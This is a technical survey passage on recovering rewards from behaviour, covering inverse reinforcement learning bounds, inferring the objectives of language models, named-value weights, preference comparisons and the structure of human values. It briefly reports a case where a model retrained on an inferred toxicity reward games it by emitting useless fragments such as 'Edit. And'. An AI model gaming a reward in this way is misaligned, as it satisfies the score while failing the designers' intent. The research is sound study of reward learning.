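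First, a classifier learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, which gives an estimate of log π. Next, the method treats log π − g as a reward and estimates the reference policy's Q-function by repeated regression. Each round predicts the immediate reward plus the previous round's discounted estimate at the next state. Finally, the method subtracts the average Q-value under μ from each action's Q-value and adds g. With a perfect classifier and perfect regressions, the result is the only compatible reward that satisfies the normalisation.

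For the noisy commuter, suppose μ chooses each action half the time and g is zero. The method then gives 0.45 to switching at Home and staying at Work, and −0.45 to the two mistakes, so the rewards don't show that the commuter prefers Work. Other data could supply g. For example, a survey could measure the commuter's average reward in each place, which in the right units is 0 at Home and 1 at Work. With those values for g and the commuter's own policy for μ, the method would recover the true reward exactly.

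One experiment tested this idea with 20 actions. The main data were 2,500 trajectories without rewards, and the second source recorded states and noisy rewards but not actions. With 5,000 trajectories from the second source, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR used only the main data and a correct reference action. DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns its values only from the steps where the demonstrator takes the reference action, had an error of 2.25.

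Up to constants and logarithms, the typical error in the reward is at most

(√C/(1 − γ)) × ( b + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(p n)) ).

C measures how well the data cover the states and actions that matter for the reference policy. d_Q and d_π measure the size of the regression and classifier classes, and p is the smallest action probability. If the probability of the demonstrator's rarest action falls from 10% to 0.1%, the last term grows tenfold, and offsetting that growth takes 100 times as much data. b measures how far applying the Bellman equation once can take a function outside the regression class. If the class is too simple, b leaves an error that more data doesn't reduce.

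This bound assumes that the classifier and every regression generalise well to new data, instead of assuming low dimension. Proving that a particular kind of network generalises this well would give a guarantee for the reward, but the proof is difficult for large networks trained in the usual way.

### Networks that represent the reward itself

Both of these methods use networks for the policy or the Q-function and compute the reward afterwards. Methods that fit a network to the reward directly have weaker known guarantees. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general bound for maximum likelihood that also covers non-linear rewards. If the demonstrator model is correct and the learner finds the best fit, the difference between the learned and demonstrated behaviour shrinks roughly as the logarithm of a covering number, divided by n. The bound does not cover error in the reward itself.

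Their bound on the weights doesn't extend to networks in the same way. In a common type of network, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the reward unchanged, so the loss is exactly flat in that direction and an error in the weights needn't mean an error in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave extending their curvature argument beyond linear rewards to future work. A bound based only on the number of parameters would give no useful guarantee for the Google Maps route model, which has more parameters than training trips.

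## Open-ended objectives: language models and human values

A route planner's objective can be a weighted list of road features, but nobody has such a list for "be helpful" or "live well". Objectives like these violate several assumptions at once, and each assumption underlies different results.

| What changes | Assumption it breaks | Results that rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody agrees on what to list | The reward is a weighted sum of d known features | Feature matching and error rates in d |
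| Preferences depend on long histories | The observer sees each state often enough to estimate the policy there | Sample bounds for small finite problems |
| New situations arise that no demonstration covers | The demonstrations cover the states that matter | Guarantees for transfer |
| Nobody knows how the person turns goals into actions | The demonstrator model is correct | Exact descriptions of the ambiguity |

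Without the last assumption, every reward fits some planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

The number of possible histories is a problem in text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens. If we treat all the text so far as the state, an observer will hardly ever see the same state twice.

Language models are easier to study than people in two ways. Writing a token only adds it to the text, so there are no dynamics to learn within a single reply. Anyone with a copy of the model can also compute the exact probability of each next token. These probabilities give the empty reward log π, which reproduces the model's behaviour but is as complicated as the model itself, whereas a useful explanation has to be much simpler.

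### Recovering a known training objective

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, looked for simple rewards in language models whose training objective they knew. They used reinforcement learning to train an "expert" version of a baseline model, rewarding low toxicity scores from a separate classifier and penalizing drift too far from the baseline. Both versions then continued the same prompts for about 20 tokens. The observer had to infer what the expert's training had rewarded from these pairs of completions.

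The inferred reward is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is the model's numerical representation of completion o, averaged over its tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B, θ has 2,048 weights, about one for every 600,000 model parameters. The reward depends only on the completion, so it can't account for how well the completion suits the prompt.

The observer assumes that the expert's completion o⁺ beats the baseline's completion o⁻ with probability

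P(o⁺ beats o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α θ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of a preference are proportional to the difference in reward. It fits the expert in this experiment more closely than most models of human demonstrators fit people. If training had exactly maximised reward minus β times the divergence from the baseline, the expert would produce a completion o with probability proportional to the baseline's probability of o times exp(R(o)/β). Given one completion from each model in random order, the odds that the first is the expert's would then be exp((R(o₁) − R(o₂))/β), the same formula with α = 1/β.

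Bou and colleagues start with a bell-shaped prior over the weights and update it on five batches of pairs, one at a time. They measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance matrix, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. The last row of the table converts this into a typical standard deviation per weight. That calculation isn't in the paper, and it uses 2,048 weights for the smaller model and 4,096 for the larger one, Llama-3.1-8B. The helpfulness task replaces the toxicity classifier with a model that scores helpfulness.

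| | Toxicity, 1B | Toxicity, 8B | Helpfulness, 1B | Helpfulness, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% | 72.5% | 72.9% |
| Log-determinant | −897 | −1,285 | −778 | −1,184 |
| Typical spread of a weight | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The larger model's log-determinants sum over twice as many weights as the smaller model's, and each weight is slightly less certain. Bou and colleagues nonetheless interpret the larger model's lower log-determinants as a sign that its reward is easier to identify.

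In the paper's main comparison, one round of fitting the smaller model on toxicity gave a log-determinant of −196 and five rounds gave −897, with almost the same accuracy (76.0% and 75.2%). By the same conversion, the volume of plausible rewards shrank by a factor of about 10¹⁵², but this takes only a 16% reduction in the spread of each of the 2,048 weights. Exact Bayesian updating would give the same result whether the data arrived in one batch or five, so the improvement must come from more data or more fitting, not from dividing the data into rounds.

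The reported spread is probably also too small, because the approximation treats the weights as independent. When two features have a correlation of 0.99, this can make each weight look about seven times more certain than it is.

A more practical test was to retrain the baseline with the inferred reward in place of the classifier. The reward from the first round led to reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Some completions shrank to fragments such as "Edit. And", which are non-toxic but useless. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier did. Ranking pairs tests a reward only on text the two models already write, whereas training searches for whatever text scores highest.

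Bou and colleagues also put irrelevant keywords into prompts. The uncertainty in the inferred reward detected the affected completions with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58. The uncertainty also had a correlation of 0.989 with a completion's distance from the training data, but this is nearly automatic because, with a linear reward and independent weights, the variance of the reward is a weighted sum of squared features, which is a kind of squared distance from the average training text. The uncertainty is a useful warning sign, but this correlation doesn't confirm that the method has measured the true ambiguity.

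The experiment therefore shows that a small linear reward can substitute for a known classifier when training small models on short completions. It did not test a model with an unknown objective, where there would be no original classifier to check the reward against.

### Demonstrators who each know one tool

Kim and colleagues tested their feasible-set method on a language model, using simulated demonstrators who were usually wrong. Each arithmetic question needed a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of the five demonstrators knew only one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of any other tool's name.

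Kim and colleagues added an output for scoring answers to Qwen2.5-1.5B and trained the model on 2,000 questions. They then tested how often it scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name on 200 other questions. This win rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

With all five demonstrators, each correct call appears in one demonstration out of five, and "unknown" appears in the other four. A method that treats frequent choices as rewarding will tend to prefer "unknown". The feasible-set method also uses a baseline that always writes "unknown" and looks for a score that favours the demonstrators over that baseline. The correct call never appears in the baseline, so giving it a higher score widens the demonstrators' lead. Much of the improvement therefore comes from knowing in advance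 that the baseline is bad.

The scoring network is far more flexible than the linear reward in the toxicity experiment, but its training covered only five tools. The recovery theorems apply to finite tables, not to this network. Kim and colleagues tested how the network ranks answers but did not train a model to maximise its score.

### Weights on named values

Another way to keep the reward small is to start from a list of values that people can name. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) assume that everyone in a society means roughly the same thing by each value but weighs the values differently. They first learn a reward for each value from experts' comparisons. Then they use maximum-entropy IRL to infer a person's non-negative weights from their behavior.

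One test simulated a high-rise fire with 1,200 states, in which firefighters balance professionalism against proximity (saving as many people as possible). The method recovered both weights to within 0.002 for all six simulated firefighters. The other test used 714 road segments from a map of Shanghai and three values: sustainability (saving fuel), comfort and efficiency (saving time). The learned drivers took the same routes as the real ones, apart from ties, but the weights were sometimes wrong. The table shows two of the ten drivers.

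| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A, true weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Driver A, learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Driver B, true weights | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Driver B, learned weights | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Driver A doesn't care about fuel, but the learned weight on fuel is above zero. More data would not help, because the learner already had each driver's exact policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that faster roads in this network also use less fuel, so a driver who cares about speed behaves much like one who cares about fuel. The type of demonstrator probably matters too. The firefighters sometimes made worse choices, and how often they did so showed how much they cared, whereas the drivers always took a best route.

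The errors had little effect on this map. The learned reward ranked 95% of random pairs of trips the same way Driver A did. The errors could matter more for a driver who switched to a car that used less fuel in slow traffic.

The weights also need careful reading because they depend on units. Measuring travel time in minutes instead of hours divides its weight by 60 without changing any choice. Both tests were simulations in which people did add up a short list of values, as the method assumes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that some societies don't share a common understanding of each value, and that a weighted sum may be too simple.

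### What comparisons add

The values were defined using comparisons because someone who always picks a over b and c reveals nothing about whether b is better than c. Asking the person to compare b and c directly would reveal this.

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much of the reward the answers to such questions can determine. In their main model, a person compares two trajectories by total discounted reward and makes mistakes at the rates given by the Bradley–Terry model. The table applies their theorems to the earlier world with 10 states and 4 actions, where the reward can depend on the next state and so has 400 entries. The counts assume unlimited data, a known noise level and that every transition is possible.

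| Data | Undetermined dimensions |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations by a noisy demonstrator | 370 |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories that all begin in one state | 10 |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories that begin in any state | 1 |
| Comparisons of fragments of any length, including empty ones | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from showing people outcomes. A surgeon's decision to operate reveals only the average value of the possible results, but someone comparing two operations can see which patient survived. This removes the ambiguity from redistributing reward over next states.

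Shaping is harder to remove. If every trajectory starts at Home, the commuter's true reward and the shaped reward that gives 9 for the trip to Work assign the same total to each whole trajectory, but comparing fragments can distinguish them. With a noise level of 1, a person with the true reward prefers one step of staying at Work to one step of staying at Home 73% of the time. The shaped reward gives 0 to both steps, so it predicts 50%.

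Noise in people's comparisons helps identify the reward, as it did with demonstrations. A person who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of their preferences. For example, knowing that they rank Work above the Café and the Café above Home doesn't tell us whether they would prefer the Café to a train that reaches Work half the time and otherwise leaves them at Home. Noiseless comparisons can therefore fail to determine even the best policy when outcomes are random. Asking people to compare lotteries fixes this, leaving only shaping, the reward's scale and the rewards of transitions that never occur undetermined.

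Skalse and colleagues stress that the strongest results depend on the exact form of the noise. These results also require seeing each pair compared many times, and they include no sample sizes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories are enough for a linear reward with p features if people report exactly how strong each preference is. For the road network, that would be four trajectories, but their experiment used 7,000 comparisons.

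Less precise comparisons can also help. In the feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues, knowing that one demonstrator beats another by at least some margin adds a linear constraint on the reward. A positive margin rules out constant rewards, and margins add up along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B by at least 0.02 and B beats C by at least 0.03, the best and worst policies must differ in value by at least 0.05 under any remaining reward.

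Reward data for language models usually comes from people comparing two replies to the same prompt. If the reward can depend on the prompt, these comparisons leave one number per prompt undetermined, because adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change how they compare. As in the economists' models, this number doesn't affect a single choice, but it matters in a longer conversation, where a reply can steer the user towards some questions and away from others. Inferring a reward from comparisons also requires a model of how people judge, and a person comparing two long conversations may miss the part that matters.

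### When the reward is known but the beliefs are not

Even knowing an agent's objective would not be enough to predict its behaviour in every environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers an observer who sees an agent's decisions, their outcomes and the utility it maximises. The agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in its current environment, but the observer can't see the model of cause and effect behind those predictions.

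In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. The first treatment works for half of those patients, and the second works for all of them. The AI then moves to a clinic where another drug gives every patient that blood pressure.

For the original 40%, the second treatment is better by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The AI has never seen the other 60% with this blood pressure, so its model could put their contribution anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6. The second treatment's total advantage in the AI's model is then between −0.4 and 0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out the first treatment if more than two thirds of patients had already had that blood pressure.

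Watching the agent in more environments can narrow this range. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, its past behaviour does not rule anything out.

Uncertainty about the goal widens the range further. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, and a patient who is healthy by the official measure is also healthy by the AI's at least 90% of the time. The guaranteed lower limit then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the two measures might be unrelated, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

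The paper also proves that behaviour can't show whether a decision is fair under an agent's model, in the sense that the expected outcome would be the same if the person had belonged to another group. Any behaviour fits both a model in which the decision is fair and one in which it isn't.

### Many separate values, or a few that explain the rest

Human values cover many outcomes that never arise. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom, a preference most people have never had a chance to show.

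On one view, this multiplies the ambiguity. People value fast cars, free speech, the survival of tigers and new television series, and no short list of principles seems to produce all of these. If each value is separate, every outcome that behaviour never involves adds another reward parameter that no amount of observation can determine, just as an unreachable state does. The problem gets worse as AI systems become able to bring about more outcomes. According to de Font-Reaulx, AI safety researchers widely assume that values are complex in this way.

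He argues that values are much more predictable, because people want most things for the sake of something else. The value of an outcome o is then

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of its effects on the expected value of other outcomes,

where r(o) is how much the person values o for itself. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccine reduces her chance of flu from 20% to 8%, and avoiding flu is worth 10 to her. If she doesn't care about the vaccine in itself or its other effects, it is worth 0.12 × 10 = 1.2. An observer who knows her beliefs and her attitude to flu can work this out without ever seeing her near a clinic.

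If ten basic values explained ten thousand outcomes in this way, an observer who knew the person's beliefs would need to learn only ten numbers, so the effective complexity would be far smaller than the number of outcomes.

The main evidence is that people already make such predictions. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, because it would threaten things nearly everyone values, such as health. Statistics about other people could explain this case too, but de Font-Reaulx points out that they are less useful for very personal situations and useless for events that have never happened. He also cites neuroscience studies in which the brain seems to calculate expected value. The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test a learning system.

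Its weakest step is inferring ends from means. If Miriam gets vaccinated, she may want to avoid flu, but she may also want to protect a grandparent or keep a job that requires it. De Font-Reaulx worries that IRL would infer that she enjoys being vaccinated. This could happen because potential shaping can move the reward from staying healthy to getting the vaccine without changing what she does. A model that represents means and ends separately can capture the difference, but her behaviour at the clinic doesn't show which explanation is right, though her reaction to news that the vaccine had stopped working might.

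The approach also requires knowing what people believe. For example, someone may want to smoke only because they think it is harmless. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should act on what this person wants now or on what they would want if they knew smoking was harmful.

So the two views differ mainly on how many basic values people have, which neither side has measured. Structure helps most when almost any set of basic values leads to the same answer. A global catastrophe would be bad for health, free speech, tigers and television, so an observer can predict that people want to avoid one without knowing how much weight they give each of these. But whether someone would accept more expensive burgers to save tigers depends on those weights, and the road experiment couldn't always recover the weights even with three named values and perfect knowledge of each driver's behaviour.
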